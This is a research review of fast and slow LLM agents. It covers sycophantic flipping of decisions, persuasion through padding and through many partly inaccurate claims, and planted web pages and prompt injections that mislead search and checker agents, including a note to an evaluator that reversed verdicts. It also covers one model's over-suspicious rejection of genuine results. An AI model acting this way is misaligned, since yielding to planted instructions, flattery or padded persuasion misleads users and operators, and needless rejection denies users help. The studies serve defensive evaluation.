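Reasoning made no difference on average when the argument was presented alone, and a modest difference when the argument challenged the judge's own decision. Differences between models were far larger. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 6% to 19% of their decisions, while Qwen3-32B changed 65% to 93%. Some of these changes would have happened without an argument, because judges did not always repeat their decisions.

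The form of a conversation can greatly affect how often a model changes its decisions. With a large reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when it saw only the opposing argument, but 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis interpret this as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

### Visible reasoning as a persuader

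Reasoning can also affect how well an agent persuades others. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, turning on a persuader's reasoning but hiding it from the target lowered the persuasion rate on factual questions by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Sending the reasoning along with the argument raised the rate by 21 points on average. The gain therefore came from the extra text the target read rather than from better arguments.

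The researchers replaced the reasoning with other material to find out what made the text persuasive. Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B was the target.

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan-7B's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
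| Gemini's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the gain remained when meaningless text replaced the reasoning. The persuasion rate rose from 47% with 20 tokens of this padding to 68% with 1,000. A single copy of the conclusion surrounded by padding reached about 73%. Like the phrases that imitate reflection, the padding gave the target no reason to change its answer.

The content of the reasoning still mattered, since Hunyuan's argument was less persuasive with Gemini's reasoning than with none. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that flawed or contradictory reasoning weakens an argument.

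The target here, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and had to reply with a single letter, which made it a fast agent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether padding would work equally well on a target that reasons. In the legal cases, some larger models did not favor the advocate who made more separate points. Gemini 3 Pro sided with that advocate only 43% to 45% of the time, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning did so 59% of the time.

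### Arguments that pass through several agents

An agent in a group may hear an argument and repeat it to another agent in its own words. Zhao and colleagues tested chains in which each agent heard the previous agent's argument, gave an answer, and then argued for that answer. One might expect a chain to weaken an argument, because the argument can fail at any link.

In one factual test, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases when it argued directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B passed the argument on. The longer chains tested all started with Llama-3-8B and ended with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

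| Agents in between | Persuasion rate, opinions | Persuasion rate, facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Two, in the other order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Three | 21.2% | 5.7% |

A chain of agents can succeed more often than direct persuasion if an agent along the way is easy to persuade and is more persuasive to the final target than the first agent is. For example, if the middle agent accepted Llama's argument 90% of the time and then persuaded DeepSeek-R1 26% of the time, the chain would succeed in 23% of cases. A slow agent at the end of a pipeline may therefore resist a weak argument it receives directly, but accept the same position after a few faster agents have rewritten the argument.

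### Why careful-looking answers convince people

People can see at a glance that an answer is long, detailed and full of links, but checking whether it is correct takes work. These features are weak evidence of correctness if incorrect answers have them almost as often. Suppose 95% of a slow agent's correct reports contain detailed reasoning and citations, and so do 90% of its incorrect ones. Seeing them multiplies the odds that a report is correct by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who treats them as strong evidence will trust the incorrect reports almost as much as the correct ones.

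People also seem to value signs of effort for their own sake. In 13 studies published in Communications Psychology, De Neys and Raoelison had participants read short descriptions of someone solving a complex problem either intuitively or deliberately. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants rated the deliberate thinkers as more intelligent and trustworthy, even when both kinds of thinker were described as 95% accurate. In one study, participants were far more likely to bet on the deliberate thinker to solve a problem.

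The preference for deliberation held in France and India, and also when participants had only a few seconds to answer or had to memorize a pattern while answering. *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the preprint of these studies, reports 3,066 participants in total. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026), a follow-up with 241 people, again found higher ratings for deliberation.

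ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 showed almost the same preference when the researchers gave them the descriptions 240 times each. An LLM judge might therefore favor an answer because it comes with signs of deliberation, but these are old models, the descriptions were of people, and the studies did not test the models as judges. De Neys told Dolan that researchers still need to study how showing an AI system's reasoning affects public trust.

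### Explanations for right and wrong verdicts

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the output of a slow agent on people. In their fact-checking system, ED2D, two teams of GPT-4o agents use evidence from Wikipedia to debate whether a claim is true, and other agents then judge the debate. Its verdicts were right on 77.9% of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes.

GPT-4o's other results on these claims partly separate the effects of reasoning and retrieval. It was right 60.0% of the time when it answered directly, 66.7% with step-by-step reasoning, 69.4% with retrieved evidence but no reasoning, and 68.0% with both. Each helped on its own, but adding reasoning to the evidence didn't improve accuracy further. The debate was more accurate than any of these, though it used many more steps.

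Han and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge claims. Half saw claims on which ED2D was right, and the other half saw claims on which it was wrong. In each half, 25 people saw only the claims, 25 also saw ED2D's verdict and debate, 25 also saw the Snopes article, and 25 also saw both explanations. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

| Shown with the claim | ED2D right, false claims | ED2D right, true claims | ED2D wrong, false claims | ED2D wrong, true claims |
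|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's debate | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes article | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

ED2D's debates raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when ED2D was right and lowered it by about 17 points when it was wrong. Han and colleagues describe the gain as comparable to the experts' effect, although people who read the Snopes articles did 5 to 8 points better. People who saw a misleading debate alongside a correct Snopes article were about 10 points less accurate than those who read the article alone.

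Since the gain and the loss are similar in size, a system like this helps readers overall only if it is right more than about half the time. At ED2D's accuracy of 77.9%, these figures imply that its readers would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw only the claims. Readers would do better still if they copied every verdict.

The participants still judged 47% of the claims correctly after a misleading debate, so they didn't accept everything they read. Han and colleagues had warned them that some explanations might be unreliable. The participants were much more critical than people showing what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. No group saw a short explanation from a fast agent, so the experiment can't show whether the debate or the evidence made ED2D more persuasive than a quick verdict would have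 been.

### Conversations full of factual claims

Conversations about politics show more directly which features of a model's text persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after.

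Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group. An instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

The claims tended to be less accurate when there were more of them. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

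| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

A typical conversation would therefore contain about one inaccurate claim, and a conversation designed to persuade as much as possible would contain six or seven. The errors don't seem to make the conversation more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not change significantly. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

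In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had been paid to prepare. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

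The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the models sent 294-word replies after less than a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Length and delay changed together, so the test can't show which mattered more. But across human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

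Readers were poor at noticing the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later.

A delay of less than a second leaves little time to reason at length or search before replying, so an agent probably doesn't have to be slow to persuade people, though it does have to write a lot. Search might make a model's claims more accurate, but neither set of experiments compared models with and without it. If false claims are only a by-product, as the 2025 results suggest, a model could become more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

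### What resistance is worth

An agent that never gives way to an argument can't be corrected by one. As with majorities, how much this hurts its accuracy depends on which side is usually right when the two disagree. For three of the challenges in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an agent that ignores every challenge. The calculation assumes that one side is right in every disagreement and that the rates of harmful and useful changes stay the same.

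| Challenge | Agent right in 20% of disagreements | Right in 50% | Right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | +22 | +8 | −7 |
| Both answers side by side | +38 | +12 | −14 |
| "The answer should be C." | +59 | +9 | −42 |

An agent that is usually wrong does best by giving way almost every time, even to a bare assertion, while one that is usually right would do better to ignore all three challenges. A coding agent may need to defer to the engineer who wrote a program but resist an anonymous comment about it, so a single instruction to stand firm can't suit both.

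Zhao and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind, which told the target to look for misleading or irrelevant statements in the message and to rely on its own knowledge. Harmful changes fell in several models, but the researchers warn that the instruction may also block useful ones. They couldn't measure this effect because the target was right at the start of every trial.

Showing a model both answers side by side seems to be a better defense than telling it to stand firm. This comparison cut harmful changes by 14 points and useful ones by 11 relative to a full rebuttal from a user, so it raises accuracy as long as the agent is right in more than about 43% of disagreements. Kim and Khashabi recommend it to users who want to correct a model. Users can open a new session and ask the model to compare the two answers.

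## What false or planted content does to each kind of agent

Only its training text and its prompt can mislead a fast agent without retrieval. A slow agent also reads outside pages, any of which may contain errors or malicious text, but it can compare them before it answers.

The chance of meeting a bad page grows quickly with the number of pages. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, had GPT-4.1 examine 8,933 Google results for 1,000 plausible queries. It judged 4.3% of them to be probable content farms, which publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. If every page has this chance of coming from a content farm, an agent that reads n pages meets at least one with probability

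1 − 0.957ⁿ

This is 36% for 10 pages and 89% for 50.

In a second check, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. The answers differed on 46 questions, and in most of these the model was more accepting of risky treatments when it used search. Some of the differences may be due to chance, which the comparison did not measure.

### How a false page reaches the answer

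Suppose a web page describes a made-up trial in which daily vitamin C halved the number of colds. The page affects an answer only if a search engine lists it and the agent opens it, believes it and repeats the claim. If the search lists the page in 50% of runs, the agent opens it in 60% of those, and it believes and repeats the claim in half of the runs where it opens the page, the claim reaches 15% of answers. Most experiments place the false page directly in the search results, so they measure the later steps and don't show how often agents are wrong on the real web.

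A citation can make a false or planted claim look sound, because the claim passes every level of grounding except source quality. Another agent that reads the report may then repeat the claim without seeing the cited page.

A page with false content may contain an honest mistake, or someone may have written it to rank well or look authoritative. In both cases the agent treats the page as evidence, and better evidence can show that it is wrong. Prompt injection instead hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to change what the agent does. It succeeds if the agent treats those instructions as a request.

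A page can mislead an agent even when it contains no errors. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. This is like giving someone a sound trial of marathon runners when they asked about office workers. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, and by 17.3 in the worst of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

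### One false page in the search results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. They tested agents with both ordinary search results and results that had one false article at the top. Several other articles supported the truth, and agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

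| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, false article on top | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |

The agents could compare sources but did little of it. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page reads per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, and the models remained confident when they were wrong. People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, though the sample was small and came from one world. GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, kept the smallest share of its accuracy. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that reasoning helped.

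Dong and colleagues varied how the agent searched while keeping the model the same. They wrote 300 test cases, each with an ordinary question and one unreliable page, and added the page to the results of the first search. The pages contained misinformation, advertising, biased or harmful content, or planted instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the unsafe answer that the page promoted. Without the page, agents gave that answer in about 0.8% of runs.

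| Model | One automatic search | Up to three searches, chosen by the model | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

Deep research was safest for every model except GPT-5-mini, which was safer when it chose its own searches. Much of the benefit seems to come from searching more. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide when to stop, it gave the unsafe answer about 74% of the time, whether its limit was three searches or nine. When it had to use every search, the rate fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. But the test favors extra searching, because only the first search returned the unreliable page.

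By contrast, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought no clear improvement when each had a single set of search results to work from. Reasoning models generally did better than the others among the 17 tested, but here again the models differed in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. When GPT-5-mini's reasoning summary discussed the credibility of its sources, 15% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 35% when it did not. Dong and colleagues report that 151 of 178 answers were unsafe when the summary did not reflect on the search results, but their other counts give only 150 unsafe answers in total. Two numbers may have been swapped, in which case 27 of the 178 were unsafe and reflecting on the results made little difference.

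### When the agent meets the false page

A false page that an agent reads early may lose its influence as better evidence comes in. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research tasks. For each task they generated documents supporting a false conclusion, and counted a failure only when the final report endorsed that conclusion. They ran two open-source deep research systems with three models each.

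No report endorsed the false conclusion when the false documents were absent, but a single one raised the rate to 54.7%. In a separate test of timing, the rate was 40.5% when the agent read the false material before starting its research, 44.2% when midway through, and 85.5% when just about to write the report. Dong and colleagues likewise found that a bad page did more harm in the third search than in the first. Long research therefore protects an agent mainly against false material it reads early, and does little against a false page it finds at the end.

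The agents could probably have recognized the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three that ran the agents, had each judged misleading after searching for evidence. Those three models still accepted the documents when their task was to write a report. Zhu and colleagues did not vary how much the agents reasoned, so the experiment can't show whether more reasoning would have prompted them to check the documents.

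### Whether agents prefer prominent sources

A high position in the search results seems to add little to a page's influence once the page is in an agent's input. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the rate was 66.2% with false documents at the front of the results and 64.5% with them at the back. For GPT-4.1-mini in Dong and colleagues' tests, it was 94.6% at the top and 90.5% at the bottom.

Rank may matter more when an agent has to choose which results to open. Dong and colleagues put the text of all five pages in the model's input, so the model didn't have to choose. Shah and Ozgur's agents chose from titles and short extracts, but the false article was always at the top, so the large falls in accuracy don't show how much its rank contributed.

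A document's apparent source has a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues kept the same false conclusion and changed either the standing of the institution behind it or the document's style.

| False document | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper from a high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper from a medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper from a low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
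| Blog from a high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article from a high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post from a high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

These agents gave more weight to text that looked like a paper without confirming that the research existed. Giving papers more weight is generally sensible, since a real paper is usually better evidence than a post.

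Agreement between pages can also mislead an agent. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with manipulated pages among the search results. The models endorsed the promoted product in anywhere from 0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash).

Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product 39% of the time with one supporting page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same page made almost no difference, and neither did rank. The model seems to have discounted copies but treated different-looking pages as independent. Because all the pages served the same seller, three were no better evidence than one, as with peers who copy one another.

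Other systems respond differently to extra documents. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, going from one false document to three raised the rate from 54.7% to 61.0% in the open-source systems and from 27% to 54% in Gemini Deep Research.

Models that searched more were not always safer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and endorsed the product in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and endorsed it in 0.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied more on what they already knew. This would protect an agent on familiar subjects but help little with a newly released product. The study did not vary reasoning.

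### False information in a group of agents

An agent that never searches can still receive false information in its prompt, for example from a colleague's notes. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using three open models and questions about common sense, morality and facts. None of the agents tried to deceive the others, but some had read a false passage.

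When an agent worked alone, a false passage relevant to the question lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, so most of the drop came from the false content. Whether the false passage resembled a rumor, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

Becker and colleagues then had groups of three agents debate for several turns and vote. None, one, two or all three had read the passage. To measure the effect of discussion, the researchers compared each debate with a vote among three agents that had read the same material but had not talked.

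A vote by itself gives considerable protection when most agents are uninformed, meaning that they have not read the false passage. Suppose such agents are right 85% of the time, misinformed ones are right 30% of the time, and they all answer independently:

| Misinformed agents | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 94% |
| 1 of 3 | 80% |
| 2 of 3 | 45% |
| 3 of 3 | 22% |

The experiment also showed that the effect of debate depended on how many agents were misinformed. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three, debate was up to 24 points better than a vote. Even so, when all three agents had read the misleading passage, the group scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. These results probably overstate the usual danger, because the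 debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading.

The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed with the group. It had more influence because it disagreed more often. The other agents also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%).

One of two remedies that Becker and colleagues tried was a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points. It did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. With one misinformed agent, it raised accuracy in only some combinations, by 6 to 10 points.

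The other remedy was a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 to 8 points for two models. Becker and colleagues point out that the verifier was used only after the agents had stated their solutions. They did not vary reasoning either.

### Warnings, filters and too much caution

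Warnings have had mixed results in search agents. Dong and colleagues found a reminder about unreliable websites largely ineffective. A separate model that filtered the results before the agent saw them cut unsafe answers by about half, although it caught only 44% of the bad pages. Chen and colleagues gave agents longer instructions to examine and cross-check sources, which lowered the rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

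Zhu and colleagues tried checking evidence both during the research and after the report was finished. In one of their systems, between 60% and 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion without any defense, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence during the research reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and having another agent check the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both lowered the rate further for two models, but for the third it was slightly worse than using either one alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

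An agent can also be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a fake add-on, but it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of the 10 cases where the search results were genuine, a fault that a test with only manipulated pages would have missed. GPT-5.4-mini gave a good answer in all 10 genuine cases but recommended the fake add-on in all 10 manipulated ones.

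### Prompt injection with reasoning on and off

Planted instructions now succeed less often than plain misinformation in many tests. In Dong and colleagues' deep research tests, planted instructions succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 57.1% for misinformation. One likely reason is that developers train models to ignore instructions that don't come from the user or operator, but a false claim contains no instruction for them to ignore.

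Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, provide the most direct evidence on reasoning. They replayed simulated office and travel tasks up to the point where an agent first read a planted instruction, then ran the rest of each task several times with reasoning off and on. The table shows how often the agent followed the instruction.

| Model | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
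|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four sets | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and workplace chat | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and workplace chat | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Reasoning helped the two Qwen models, hurt Gemini and Nemotron, and made no clear difference to SmolLM3. Jia and colleagues suggest that an agent uses its reasoning to weigh the planted request against the user's and may end up following either one, but they did not test this directly. All the models continued from steps that Qwen3-8B had taken without reasoning, so the rates might differ if each had done the whole task itself.

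Leading models have much lower rates, which leaves less room for reasoning to matter. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when the model operated a computer, single attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time with extended thinking and 0.39% with standard thinking. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.0% and 14.4%. The difference between the models is far larger than the difference between settings for either one. "Standard" may not mean that reasoning was off. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, notes a further improvement.

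Reasoning also makes an agent's response to a planted instruction harder to predict. For most of the models Jia and colleagues tested, two runs from the same point had the same outcome 90% to 99% of the time with reasoning off, but only 65% to 94% with it on. An agent that ignores a planted instruction once may therefore follow it the next time, so a developer who tests each case only once could miss the problem.

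## Combining fast and slow agents in one pipeline

Operators can combine a fast agent with a slow one so that they pay for the slow one only where it helps. A router picks one agent before either answers. In a cascade, the fast agent answers first and passes uncertain cases to the slow one. The fast agent can also talk to the user while the slow one works, or check what the slow one produces.

### A router that chooses before answering

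A router estimates how hard a question is and sends it to one agent, which answers alone. A shop might send "When do you open?" to a fast agent and a disputed invoice to a slow one. RouteLLM trains its router on data about which answers people preferred.

Routing is difficult because the router must judge a question before any agent has tried to answer it. Six decision models that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 58% and 67% on routing questions, and each scored lower on these than on the benchmark as a whole. The test covered single decisions, so it doesn't show how a complete router would perform.

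StartLux Auto combines fast and slow responses in a single model by deciding for each task whether to reason. In SO-Arena, it was far slower than StartLux Instant and scored no higher overall. The two are different models, so poor routing may not be the only cause.

### A cascade that escalates uncertain cases

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that picks the better of two answers. The fast stage is Jev and the slow stage is GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

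1. Jev judges the pair twice, once in each order.
2. The software averages Jev's two probabilities for each answer.
3. If the higher average is at least 0.9, Jev's verdict stands.
4. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict, and its own verdict is final.

Suppose Jev gives an answer a probability of 0.96 when it comes first and 0.78 when it comes second. The average is 0.87, so the pair goes to GPT-6 Astra, even though Jev chose the same answer both times.

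Li and colleagues set the 0.9 threshold using 96 other pairs, then simulated the cascade on 1,610 new ones. They also tested the cascade live on two more sets of questions, with stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

| Questions | Jev alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cascade | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
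| Difficult questions of correctness (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Both of these sets | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41% |
| Live test on new questions (570 pairs) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On ordinary preferences, the cascade was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone because the two judges made different mistakes and Jev's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. Jev was much weaker in the live test, where the cascade kept GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by escalating most pairs to that model, so it saved little.

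A cascade shortens the typical wait more than the longest waits. When Li and colleagues ran the original version live on 510 pairs, the median time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 Astra alone. An escalated pair took 2.50 seconds because both judges had to evaluate it. The slowest 5% of pairs took at least 4.26 seconds in the cascade and 4.49 with GPT-6 Astra alone.

Jev and GPT-6 Astra are different models, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning off and on. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, the set of difficult correctness questions, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% with reasoning. The model then took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, while a decision model of the same size took 0.7 seconds. Neither stage of any of these cascades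 used search, so the slow stage could not supply a missing fact.

### A fast agent that talks while a slow one works

In this arrangement, the fast agent responds to the user immediately. If the user asks whether vitamin C prevents colds, the slow agent might search for trials while the fast agent asks whether the user trains for marathons. The slow agent writes its findings in notes that both agents can read, and the fast agent turns them into a reply.

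Google DeepMind researchers described such a design, called Talker-Reasoner, in 2024, using a sleep coach as the example. The Talker holds the conversation while the Reasoner plans, calls tools and updates a shared memory. The Talker reads the latest version of that memory.

The pipeline is weakest before the notes are ready, because if the fast agent answers the question itself, the user may act on that answer and never see the correction. An operator can limit the fast agent to clarifying questions and progress reports until the slow agent has finished. To see whether the limit is needed, the operator could count how often the fast agent's early answers conflict with the later ones.

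### A fast checker of a slow agent's output

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so a fast agent may be able to check work that it could not do. For example, decision models rarely complete long tasks, but some can tell whether another agent has completed one.

Subramanian gave several judges the records of 292 web tasks, 32% of which the agents had completed. Each judge read the goal, the agent's steps and the final page, and estimated whether the agent had succeeded. When Jev reported a success, it was right 87.5% of the time, but it recognized only 53% of the successes. When the decision model pplx-decider reported a success, it was right 77% of the time, and it recognized 71% of the successes. Pplx-decider ranked the tasks by likelihood of success about as well as two leading language models with reasoning.

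All the judges were poor at detecting side effects, which are unintended changes an agent makes while doing a task. One small decision model, Kev-4B, never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so it missed every one at a threshold of 0.5. A fast checker may therefore confirm that an agent placed an order but miss that it also changed the delivery address.

A slow model can help a fast checker by writing a reference answer. In another of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer for each question, and a decision model checked whether each of 16 candidate answers agreed with it. The pipeline then picked the candidate with the best score.

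| Method | Picked a correct answer | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with a reference from GPT-5.6 | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning, scoring all 16 | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, scoring all 16 | 94.6% | $0.1308 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, scoring all 16 | 75.7% | $0.0027 |

The method costs a sixteenth as much as scoring every candidate with GPT-5.6 because the slow model runs once per question instead of 16 times. Most of the accuracy comes from the reference. Without one, the best decision model picked a correct answer 79.3% of the time. These questions have a single right answer, but on RewardBench 2, where the judge chooses among four responses, a reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, perhaps because a good response can differ from the reference.

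A checker also reads whatever the slow agent wrote or copied, including planted instructions. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers. The note reversed 23% of correct verdicts from the decision model Jev and 49% from another, Mercury-Decide, but less than 5% from five other decision models. It reversed about 1% or fewer from two language models with reasoning. The decision models differ so much that an operator needs to test a particular checker before relying on it.

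### What a cascade costs and what it gains

Every case in a cascade pays for the fast agent, and a share e of cases also pays for the slow one. The average cost per case is therefore

c_fast + e × c_slow

Lukassen and colleagues found that the median LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much as the median decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it had to write an explanation. With c_fast = 1, c_slow = 37 and e = 0.2, the cascade costs 1 + 0.2 × 37 = 8.4, compared with 37 for the slow agent alone.

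At this ratio, the share of cases escalated determines most of the bill. Halving the price of the fast agent would save 0.5, while halving the share escalated would save 3.7. A router that sent the same 20% of cases straight to the slow agent would cost 0.8 + 7.4 = 8.2, plus the cost of routing. Skipping the fast agent on hard cases therefore saves very little, and the cascade has the advantage that the fast agent's attempt can inform the decision to escalate.

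The saving disappears when the two agents have similar prices. Clef, the most expensive decision model in the comparison, cost $0.20 per 1,000 judgments, and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.31. A cascade from Clef to Haiku would cost more than Haiku alone if it escalated more than about a third of cases.

The formula also assumes that all cases cost the same. Li and colleagues' cascade escalated 31.5% of pairs but cost 41% of GPT-6 Astra's fee for all pairs, which implies that an escalated pair cost about 1.3 times as much as an average one.

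The accuracy of a cascade is

(1 − e) × k + e × s

where k is the fast agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps and s is the slow agent's accuracy on the cases it receives. Both depend on which cases the fast agent passes on. Suppose the fast agent gets 80 of 100 cases right. The slow agent would get 60% of the other 20 right, and 97.5% of the 80, so its accuracy alone would be 90%. The cascade escalates 20 cases and costs 8.4 per case in every row below.

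| Fast agent's mistakes among the 20 escalated cases | Accuracy on kept cases (k) | Accuracy on escalated cases (s) | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (unsure of every mistake) | 100% | 60% | 92.0% |
| 15 | 93.8% | 69.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 (confidence is uninformative) | 80% | 90% | 82.0% |
| 0 (sure of every mistake) | 75% | 97.5% | 79.5% |

In the first row, the cascade is more accurate than the slow agent at less than a quarter of the cost. In the last row, the operator pays for 20 slow answers and gets slightly lower accuracy than with the fast agent alone.

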